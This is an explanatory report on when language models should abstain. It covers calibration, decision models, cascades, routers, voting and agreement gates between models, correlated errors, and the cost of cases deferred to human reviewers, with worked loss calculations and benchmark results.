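On TriviaQA, the selector released 50% more answers than the P(True) filter, with a lower risk. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the filter. Recalibrating P(True) had cut the filter's coverage from 71% to 20% but left its AUROC unchanged, because the scores kept the same order. Recalibration can give a model a better balance between coverage and risk, but reducing risk at the same coverage requires a more informative score.

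The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. The four variants took nearly 24 hours to train, compared with under two for the selector, and the differences among the variants changed from run to run. According to the paper, one likely obstacle is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same question. If all of them are answers, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and cancels out, so a model that never tries abstaining can't learn when abstaining would be better.

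On NQ-Open, even the selector did worse than never answering. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it released were marked correct. Strict marking explains part of this, since a review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct ones that the automatic marking had rejected. With those corrections, the selector still did slightly worse than never answering, though the difference was within the margin of error. A selector trained on one set of questions needs new marked cases before it can be used on another.

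Both studies leave open why trained models do better when they do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate two possible reasons. Training may help a model answer more questions correctly, or it may help it choose which questions to decline. At a coverage of c:

risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the share of questions the original model got wrong. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose the original model was wrong on 40 of 100 questions and coverage is now 50%. If 32 of the 50 abstentions were on those questions, D is 0.64 and the risk is 0.80 − 0.64, or 16%. If training also corrected a net three answers, A is 0.06 and the risk falls to 10%.

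Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. The share was 59.5% when the original model abstained using a threshold on its word probabilities, and 84.6% when it used a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers.

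They therefore tried training models for accuracy alone and adding a threshold afterwards. With a probe as the confidence score, average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and 8 to 9 points lower than with two other methods of abstention training. The advantage over TruthRL came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and results on the other two models were about equal.

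The threshold also gave much more control than changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining, which moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings as k went from 1.3 to 4. Mohamadi and colleagues got a far wider range of coverage, but with larger penalties and on math instead of factual recall. For a deployer with several uses and different values of k, one accurate model with an adjustable threshold is more practical.

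Accuracy training often made a model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama 3.1, but a probe refitted after training still performed well. A threshold that worked on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next, more accurate one.

These experiments used small open-weight models, but developers can also include abstention training when they build a complete model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which about 3% of the material trained the model to answer factual questions only when it could answer them correctly. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions it could answer stayed roughly stable. A buyer of a hosted model can't repeat this training, but can add semantic entropy or a selector that reads only the question and the answer.

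### Decision models and the Decision Index

A decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Given a customer's message and a list of departments, for example, it might return 97% for billing. It can't answer an open question unless someone supplies the possible answers. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev, the first well-known decision model, on 15 September 2026, and others soon followed.

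In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 2 of its Decision Index, which tests such models on documents, factual knowledge, reasoning and consistency. Most of its tests use a Decision Score that rewards calibrated confidence:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if wrong. A right answer scores 99.5 at 90% confidence and 92 at 60%, while a wrong answer scores 9.5 at 90% and 32 at 60%. If a model's answers are right 60% of the time, it averages 68 by reporting 60% confidence and 63.5 by reporting 90%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its average score.

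The score equals the average payoff, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, from answering when p is above the threshold and passing the question on otherwise. By Chow's rule, half of that range corresponds to k below 2 and only a tenth to k above 10. The score suits a buyer who doesn't know k, but a hospital should measure results at its own threshold.

Rewarding calibration changes the rankings. On a test in which a model must get all 15 answers about a document right, Clef passed 36% of documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24%, but their Decision Scores were equal because Celeris was better calibrated. Overall, Drex Max v1.1 and GLiDE v1.2 led the decision models with 73 points. Two small language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 (77) and GPT-6 Luna (76), scored higher, but Luna cost 15 times as much as Drex Max and took about 40 times as long. So models built to give probabilities don't always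 give the best probabilities. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) also found that the stated confidence of three leading Claude models was better calibrated than Jev's probabilities.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

Evidence from familiar tasks suggests that decision models can be made to abstain when they should. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets and found that its probabilities for multiple-choice questions were well calibrated. Accuracy also rose steadily as the least confident answers were withheld.

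Other tests are less reassuring. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) uses newly generated questions whose answers follow from stated rules, so no model could have seen them in training. In one task, a model had to set the priority of a support ticket. Rewording the rule changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed a line of the ticket so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave its top choice an average probability of 89%, whereas a well-calibrated model would have given it about 50%.

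Jev's confidence was generally too low on this benchmark, which can be just as harmful as overconfidence. In a test with phishing emails, a missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the right policy was to flag any email with more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the policy flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of them harmless. When one kind of mistake counts far more than the other, the threshold is close to 0% or 100%, where a small error in the probabilities can change almost every decision.

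A deployer can correct such errors with marked cases, but one correction per model is not enough. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model erred in different directions on different questions. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports that a correction fitted on artificial questions made the probabilities worse on real ones.

A field labeled "confidence" may not be a probability. According to Brom, Jev's field is (m × p − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of options and p is the probability. On a yes-or-no question, a reading of 0.9 therefore means a probability of 95%, so a deployer who reads it as 90% would withhold more answers than intended.

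A model's confidence can be well calibrated on the information it has been given and still not reflect what is missing. Brom cites *Beyond Answer Confidence* (2026), an audit of Jev by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, for the finding that calibration on familiar tasks doesn't reveal missing knowledge. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), Jev's confidence separated its mistakes from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.83, but this fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, when the mistake came from an out-of-date summary in the input. A clinic's model could likewise report high confidence in a wrong dose because the patient's record lists last year's weight, and no confidence threshold would catch the error.

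A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its confidence is. *System Switch* (2026) compared five decision models that each got 54% to 60% of a set of commands right. Their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the least informative confidence. Buyers who plan to use a threshold should therefore compare the models' risk on their own cases, at the coverage they need, before ruling out a slightly less accurate one.

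## When is it better to combine models than to choose one?

A buyer choosing between a more accurate model and one that abstains more reliably can use both. This helps if one model correctly answers questions that the other can't, or if their disagreements expose errors. If both models get the same questions right and wrong, the buyer pays for a second model without getting better answers.

### Four ways to combine models

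In a cascade, one model handles every case first. If its confidence is high enough, the software releases its answer. If not, the case goes to another model, which answers or abstains.

Before any model answers, a router predicts from the question which model will do best and sends the question only to that model.

In a vote, several models answer the same question and the most common answer wins. The system abstains if no answer gets enough votes.

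An agreement gate sends the question to two models and releases an answer only if both give it. Otherwise, the question goes to review. A veto is less strict because the checking model doesn't have to reach the same answer. It only blocks answers it rates as too doubtful.

The expected loss per question has the same form in all four:

loss = k × error rate + abstention rate + price

The rates are for the whole system, and the cost of running the models is expressed as a fraction of the cost of one abstention. If an abstention costs $20 and the model calls cost 50 cents, that fraction is 0.025. The arrangements differ in where the three terms come from.

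| | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Models paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | the first model's errors, plus the second's errors on cases passed to it | the second model's abstentions on those cases | the first always, the second only when used |
| Router | each model's errors on the cases it receives | each model's abstentions on those cases | the chosen model and the router |
| Vote | cases where a wrong answer wins | cases where no answer wins | all |
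| Agreement gate | cases where both models give the same wrong answer | cases where they differ or both abstain | both |

### Why separate scores can't predict the result

Suppose Gemini 4 Argon answers first and GPT-6 Astra takes the questions Argon declines. In the September results, Argon declines 42.5% of questions. GPT-6 Astra answers 63% of all questions correctly, but that score doesn't show how many of the questions Argon declines it would get right.

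If GPT-6 Astra correctly answers all 42.5 questions that Argon declined, the cascade gets 92.5 right. At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra correctly answers all 57.5 questions that Argon answered, so only 5.5 of its right answers are on the declined questions, and the cascade gets 55.5 right. The table also shows the cascade's score if the two models' results were unrelated, so that GPT-6 Astra did as well on the declined questions as on any others.

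| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Loss at k = 2 | Loss at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon alone | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 63 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 55.9 | 112.5 |
| Cascade, best case | 92.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 37.5 |
| Cascade, results unrelated | 76.8 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 38.8 | 85.4 |
| Cascade, worst case | 55.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 70.9 | 150.1 |

At either value of k, the cascade could be far better than both models, worse than both, or no different from GPT-6 Astra alone. Its results are identical to GPT-6 Astra's if GPT-6 Astra gets everything right that Argon does and repeats all of Argon's errors.

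A cascade formula needs the accuracy of the answers accepted from the first model and the accuracy of the second model on the remaining cases. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains why a model's overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use. The cascade selects which answers to accept and which cases to pass on, so neither group may be representative of all cases.

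Under Chow's rule, passing the declined cases to a second model reduces the loss, leaving price aside, only if that model answers them correctly often enough to meet the rule's threshold, which is 80% at k = 5. GPT-6 Astra's answers are right only 77% of the time across all questions, so the cascade loses slightly more than Argon alone at k = 5, even when the two models' results are unrelated. Argon probably declines the harder questions, so GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on those is likely to be lower than 77%.

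A buyer can measure it by running both models on the same few hundred questions from its own work and counting GPT-6 Astra's right and wrong answers on the questions Argon declined.

### What cascades achieve

Cascades of language models began with *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which proposed one as a way to save money. The paper reported that its system could match GPT-4, then the best model, at up to 98% lower cost, or improve on GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. At the time, prices differed between models by a factor of a hundred, and many questions were easy enough for the cheap ones.

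Later tests found smaller accuracy gains than that saving might suggest. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, with nine ways of scoring confidence on five benchmarks. The best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

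Bouchard traces this limit to what confidence scores measure. A low score may mean that a question is hard for this particular model, or that it is hard for every model. Passing the question to another model can help only in the first case. He showed this with simulated scores that separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.9. Adding a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only the current model's correctness, but the benefit disappeared at the same AUROC when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared. A high AUROC is therefore enough for deciding when to abstain, but not for deciding when to ask another model.

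The next model also has to be better on the cases it receives. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that a cascade based on confidence was a worse choice than always using the mid-tier GPT-4.1 mini. The larger GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the mini model on the test's graduate-level science questions, so a buyer who assumed the larger model was stronger would have paid more without getting more correct answers.

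In the usual cascade, the last model must answer, but for high-stakes uses it should be able to abstain. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, asked whether the earlier models should be able to abstain as well. They gave each earlier model two confidence thresholds. The cascade releases the model's answer if its confidence is above the upper threshold, passes the question to the next model if it is between the two, and abstains at once if it is below the lower one. The reasoning is that if a small model has very low confidence on a question, the large one will probably abstain anyway.

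Letting earlier models in a cascade abstain, rather than only the last one, cut the cost of running the models by 13% and errors by 5% on average across six benchmarks, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. The combined loss fell by only 2.2%, and it rose on one benchmark. Most of the benefit came where running costs mattered and abstentions carried little penalty. A clinic that pays a specialist for every abstention would gain little from saving fractions of a cent on the model.

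### What routers achieve

A router has less information than a cascade because it must choose a model before any answer has been generated. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets. With a pool of 13 leading models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several did worse than GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, although the comparison isn't quite fair because it chose from a different pool of models.

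A perfect router, which always picks a model that will be right if there is one, would do far better. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) compares the averages from a separate test with 20 small models, where the gap is clearest.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6% |

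The best router did slightly worse than a fixed rule that gives each dataset to the model that does best on it. The rule relies on hindsight, but its score suggests that routers mostly learn which model is good at which subject. A law firm with two practice areas could get much of the benefit of a router by testing its models on each area and using the best one for each.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Routing Plateau* (2026) after testing 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best methods were only 0.22 points apart on average, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. A simple method that looks up similar past questions and chooses the model that worked for them came second overall. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further training together added 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues think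 that the question alone gives too little information to predict which model will get it right, and that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt.

Some recent systems combine the two methods, choosing at each step whether to stop and, if not, which model to try next. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reports a score 2.17 points higher than GPT-5's at 31.6% lower cost.

None of these tests included abstention, so they are weak evidence about which router is best at a high k. Sorting questions by how much harm an error would do, as in the earlier example of keeping dangerous questions away from GPT-6 Astra, doesn't require predicting which model will be right. A pharmacy, for example, can probably recognize a dosing question more reliably than a router can predict which model will answer it correctly. If the dangerous questions have only a moderate k, they can go to Argon instead of bypassing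 both models. If 10 of 100 questions have a k of 5 and the rest have a k of 1, and each model is equally accurate on both kinds, this split would lose about 41 units, compared with 45 for GPT-6 Astra alone and 53 for Argon alone.

### Models make many of the same mistakes

Votes and agreement gates depend on models making different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same ones. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

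| | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. The most accurate models, which a buyer would most like to combine, are therefore likely to be the least useful for checking each other.

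Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

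Using models from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise advises measuring how models behave instead of counting suppliers.

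Some measures exaggerate how much models share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) raises the broader objection that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects, and that some questions are hard for everyone. This matters less to a buyer than to someone who wants to know whether developers are building models that are too alike, because a wrong answer that both models give will pass an agreement gate whether the cause is shared training data or a trick question.

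### When a vote helps

Shared errors limit how much a vote can achieve. If n voters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent voters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten small judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 4.8, which is 1 divided by the correlation. The three leading models have a correlation of 0.56, so they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models.

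Three independent judges that are each right 92% of the time would reach 98% by majority vote. The three leading models reached 93.3% as a panel, about one point above their individual average. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the models averaged 71% individually, and the panel scored 68%.

Independence isn't enough by itself, because a weak judge adds errors as well as new evidence. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but the three leading models still did better on their own.

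*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models share errors. But their panel isn't a fair test of voting in general, since the weakest model was right only 58% of the time and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. A vote among the three or four best models might have done better. A buyer who already knows which model is best still needs evidence from its own cases that voting helps before letting weaker models outvote the best one.

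### When an agreement gate helps

A gate can be useful even where a vote isn't, because it only has to detect that the models disagree, not find the right answer.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right and never abstain. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm. The table compares a pair that errs on unrelated questions with a pair that errs mostly on the same ones.

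| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong answers released | 2.4 | 9 |
| Cases sent to review | 33.6 | 16 |
| Loss at k = 2 | 38.4 | 34 |
| Loss at k = 10 | 57.6 | 106 |

One model alone would lose 40 units at k = 2 and 200 at k = 10, so either gate is an improvement. Shared errors let more wrong answers through, but they also lead to fewer disagreements and so fewer reviews. Up to a k of about 2.7, the pair with shared errors is better. At higher values, a buyer should look for models whose errors differ and expect more reviews.

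Agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is right. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for students in math tutoring sessions. Their agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the joint verdict of human experts was only 0.52 to 0.60. The experts had agreed less before they settled on that verdict, so some of these cases were debatable. Even so, a gate that releases answers when the models agree would have released many that the experts rejected.

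A model's agreement with itself can be even weaker evidence that its answer is correct. Ding drew 50 answers to each question, and when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### A test with missing legal authorities

The most detailed test of gates for this purpose is *Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026. It uses passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage is missing the holding, a short statement of what the earlier court decided, which the model has to pick from five candidates. The study adds a sixth option, "none of these", and makes it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

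The study tested four decision models and six text-writing models. The last column below is calculated from the study's other figures and combines altered and unaltered items.

| | Chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing | Abstained needlessly when it was present | Wrong citations per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18.1 |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 19.9 |
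| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 25.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35.3 |
| **Text-writing models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 18.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34.4 |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 37.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48.5 |

Over the whole test, Jev made only about 0.6 fewer wrong citations per 100 items than Gemini, and it abstained needlessly on about 15 more. It wrongly answered the fewest altered items, but it also chose wrong holdings on unaltered ones. The break-even ratio between the two models is therefore around 25, and at that k a lawyer would do better to check everything. If most questions have an answer, a model's behavior on unanswerable ones is a poor guide to its total errors.

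The study then combined decision models with text-writing ones, using a veto, an agreement gate or a cascade with the decision model first. The veto and the cascade need thresholds, which the study set on 30% of the items. It measured all results on the other 70%.

A gate that accepted Gemini's answer only when Perplexity's pplx-decider gave the same one cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. It also raised needless reviews, in which a case went to a person even though the right holding was present, from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 items, the gate prevented 9.0 wrong citations and added 9.7 needless reviews, so it is worth using when k, the harm of a wrong citation relative to that of a needless review, exceeds 9.7 ÷ 9.0, or about 1.1.

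pplx-decider is a surprising choice of checker, since it chose a wrong holding in more than half of the altered items. It works because it doesn't always choose the same wrong holding as Gemini. But its errors are far from independent. It was wrong on about a quarter of all items, so if its errors had nothing to do with Gemini's, it would have repeated at most about a quarter of them. It repeated half.

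The next table gives the loss per 100 items for Gemini alone, the gate, and sending every item to a person. As in the study, only needless reviews count as a loss.

| k | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate | A person checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 | 68.6 |

This gate is the best of the three when k is between about 1.1 and 6. Above that, it lets through too many wrong citations, so the buyer needs a stricter rule.

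The study's comparison, which covers more policies, supports the same conclusion. At k = 1, the study describes a decision model alone as nearly as good as any other option. It gives the example of d1-ultra, which made 19.5% wrong citations at a thirtieth of Gemini's price, although its total loss, including needless reviews, would be about 26 units, compared with 21 for Gemini. At k = 5, a combination was best for every pair of models tested. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of all items to review and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

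The break-even ratio of 1.1 favors the gate because of how the study counts reviews. When the right holding is missing and the case goes to a person, the study treats that as a correct result and assigns no cost to the person's time. This makes sense if the lawyer would have had to search for the right authority anyway. A firm that pays for each review, needed or not, should count them all, which raises the break-even ratio to between about 1.3 and 2.1. That is still low for legal work, so the gate is still worth using.

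The result may also carry over only partly to practice, where the right holding is probably missing in fewer than 31% of cases. The gate would then catch fewer errors and hold up more correct citations, which would raise the break-even ratio. The study also didn't test other ways an authority can go wrong, such as when a later court has overruled the case or the case doesn't exist. The text-writing models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and each kind of model had only one prompt. All the opinions are public, so models may have seen them in training. Replacing the names and citations with invented ones lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 points, which suggests that the models didn't depend on recognizing the cases.

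Firms that can't send client documents to an outside service could run the checking model themselves. In the study, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was trained only on Jev's probabilities, without any marked answers. After 90 minutes of training on one graphics card, it was nearly as accurate as Jev (63.8% against 63.9%) and abstained about as often. It also picked up Jev's mistakes, so it would be a poor choice to pair with Jev in a gate.

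### What combining models costs

Having a second model check the first can add very little cost. Adding pplx-decider to Gemini raised the cost of the model calls by about 1%. Using it to check the cheaper GLM 5.3 Flash gave fewer wrong citations than Gemini alone (12.8%), at a ninth of Gemini's cost.

A cascade is cheaper than sending every case to the second model only if the share of cases the first model settles exceeds the first model's price divided by the second's. A first model that costs a tenth as much must therefore settle more than 10% of the cases. A cascade from Argon to GPT-6 Astra can't save money, because Argon is the more expensive of the two. If Argon passed 42.5% of the longer tasks in Artificial Analysis' ranking to GPT-6 Astra, the average cost would be about $5.37 per task, against $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra alone, so only better answers could justify the cascade.

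Delay may cost more than the models do. In a cascade, cases passed to the second model wait for both models. The models in a vote or a gate can run at the same time, but the user still waits for the slowest. Li and colleagues estimated response times of 262 seconds for Qwen3-Thinking and 32 seconds for GLM-4.6, two models of similar accuracy and price. If delay costs $1 per minute, running the slow model alongside the fast one as a check would add almost $4 to every case.

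Combined systems also need more upkeep. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) notes that many routers need retraining whenever the pool of models changes. When a model is updated, cascades and vetoes need new thresholds, and a gate needs a new test of how often its two models make the same mistakes. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that rules for passing cases to the next stage don't alone check how many wrong answers each stage accepts. A deployer therefore needs cases from every stage whose answers have been checked, including the easy ones that the first model answers without passing them on.

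Combining models also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a gate releases a wrong dose, each supplier can argue that its model was only one of two, and the person who set up the gate may never have seen the case. The deployer should record each model's answer and the rule that released the final one, and should put one named person in charge of the thresholds. *Commit or Abstain?* argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, not its vendor, should decide how much risk to accept. This matters even more with two vendors, because neither controls how often the combined system is wrong.

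## What happens to the cases that a model hands to people?

Abstaining moves work from a model to people. Suppose an organization gets 10,000 questions a day, all as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and a person spends five minutes on each one the model declines. In the September results, Gemini 4 Argon declines 42.5% of questions and GPT-6 Astra declines 18.1%. Argon would therefore create about 354 hours of review a day, and GPT-6 Astra about 151. If each reviewer works seven hours a day, the organization would need 51 reviewers with Argon or 22 with GPT-6 Astra.

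### When reviewers are scarce

A fixed cost per abstention makes sense only if the organization can hire more reviewers at the same wage, and many can't. Imperial College London puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29%, with a forecast of 39% by 2029.

Suppose the organization has 30 reviewers, who can handle 2,520 cases a day. Argon sends them 4,250, so the backlog grows by 1,730 a day. After five days, 8,650 cases are waiting, and a new case waits more than three working days for review. The wait keeps growing until the organization hires more reviewers or sends them fewer cases.

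Queues also form when a team can keep up on average, because cases arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. For one reviewer who averages five minutes per case, a standard formula for random arrivals and handling times gives an average wait of 5 × u/(1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
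| 95% | 95 minutes |
| 99% | more than 8 hours |

At the same load, a large team that shares one queue has much shorter waits than a single reviewer, but its waits also climb steeply as the load nears 100%. If each minute of delay costs a clinic $1, a single reviewer going from 80% to 95% busy would add $75 to the cost of every abstention.

When a team is full, each deferral also takes a place that another case could have used. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, a review costs $5, and reviewers are always right. Then k is 10, and the model should defer any case it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. If that sends the team too many cases, the organization has to lower the threshold until the team can handle them all. If that happens at 75%, the effective k is only 4, which means that a deferral effectively costs $12.50. The extra $7.50 is the value of a place in the queue, so it is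 worth hiring more reviewers if they can review additional cases for less than $12.50 each.

A lower effective k favors models that abstain less. The organization with 30 reviewers could still use Argon for its most dangerous questions. If each model's abstention rate is the same for every kind of question, sending 19% of questions to Argon and the rest to GPT-6 Astra would keep the reviewers busy 90% of the time.

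*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) analyzes this problem for online platforms, where people can't review every post. Earlier theory assumed that each deferral carried a fixed penalty and got an immediate response. In the paper's model, the delay depends on how many posts the algorithm sends to reviewers and the order in which they read them. The proposed algorithm balances classification errors, the harm from posts that nobody reviews, and the delay. Reviews also supply the algorithm's training data, so a long queue slows its learning. A deployer could apply the same idea by lowering its confidence threshold when the queue gets long, so that the model defers only the most doubtful cases.

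A deployer setting a threshold for human review needs to know what the reviews added by a looser threshold would find, because the average across all reviews can overstate it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, describes a screening center where an AI system picked out 1,345 scans for an additional human review. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. A stricter threshold would have picked out 896 scans and found ten of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews therefore found only one, a much lower rate than the average. They may well still be worth doing, since about 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading of about a minute.

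### Which cases should a person take?

A confidence threshold sends people the cases the model is least sure about, but people don't always do better than the model on those cases. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, also takes the person's accuracy into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues and describes later extensions to several experts.

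Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the most accurate policy hands a case to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. A threshold of 80% leads to the wrong choice in both of the imaginary cases below.

| | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Threshold of 80% | Learning to defer |
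|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 60% | 55% | Person decides | Model decides |
| Clear scan, with a history only the doctor knows | 85% | 97% | Model decides | Person decides |

If reviews cost money, the person has to be more accurate than the model by enough to cover the cost of their time. This is the earlier rule for human reviewers, except that the person's accuracy, h, now varies from case to case.

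To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "pass it on" to the model's list of possible answers. Each training example needs the right answer and a record of whether the person got it right. The model then learns to minimize:

loss = −log P(right answer) − c × log P(pass it on)

Here c is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Training always rewards the model for giving the right answer a higher probability, but it rewards passing the case on only if the person got it right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the most accurate policy. The designer can reduce the weight on cases that the person gets right, so that a small model concentrates on the others.

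They tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with a simulated person whose errors matched those of real annotators. This person was correct on about 91% of cats and 98% of horses. The rival method trained one model to classify the photographs and another to predict the person's accuracy, then handed a photograph to the person when the second model was more confident than the first.

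| | Cases passed on | Accuracy on the model's own cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100% | – | 95.2% |
| Separate confidence scores | 20.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Learning to defer | 48.3% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Learning to defer prevented 1.2 more errors per 100 cases than the simpler method, but it needed 28 more reviews, or about 23 for each additional error prevented. The simpler method is therefore the better choice unless preventing an error is worth more than 23 reviews. It also nearly matched the person's accuracy with a fifth of the reviews.

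Better estimates of uncertainty can reduce the number of cases that a model hands to people. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added uncertainty estimates to learning to defer and tested the result on chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lung. The share of patients passed to doctors fell from 69% to 36%, while the score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms stayed the same.

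### CoDoC: when to rely on the clinician

Most buyers can't retrain the model they use. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, doesn't require retraining because it adds a separate deferral rule to a finished model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

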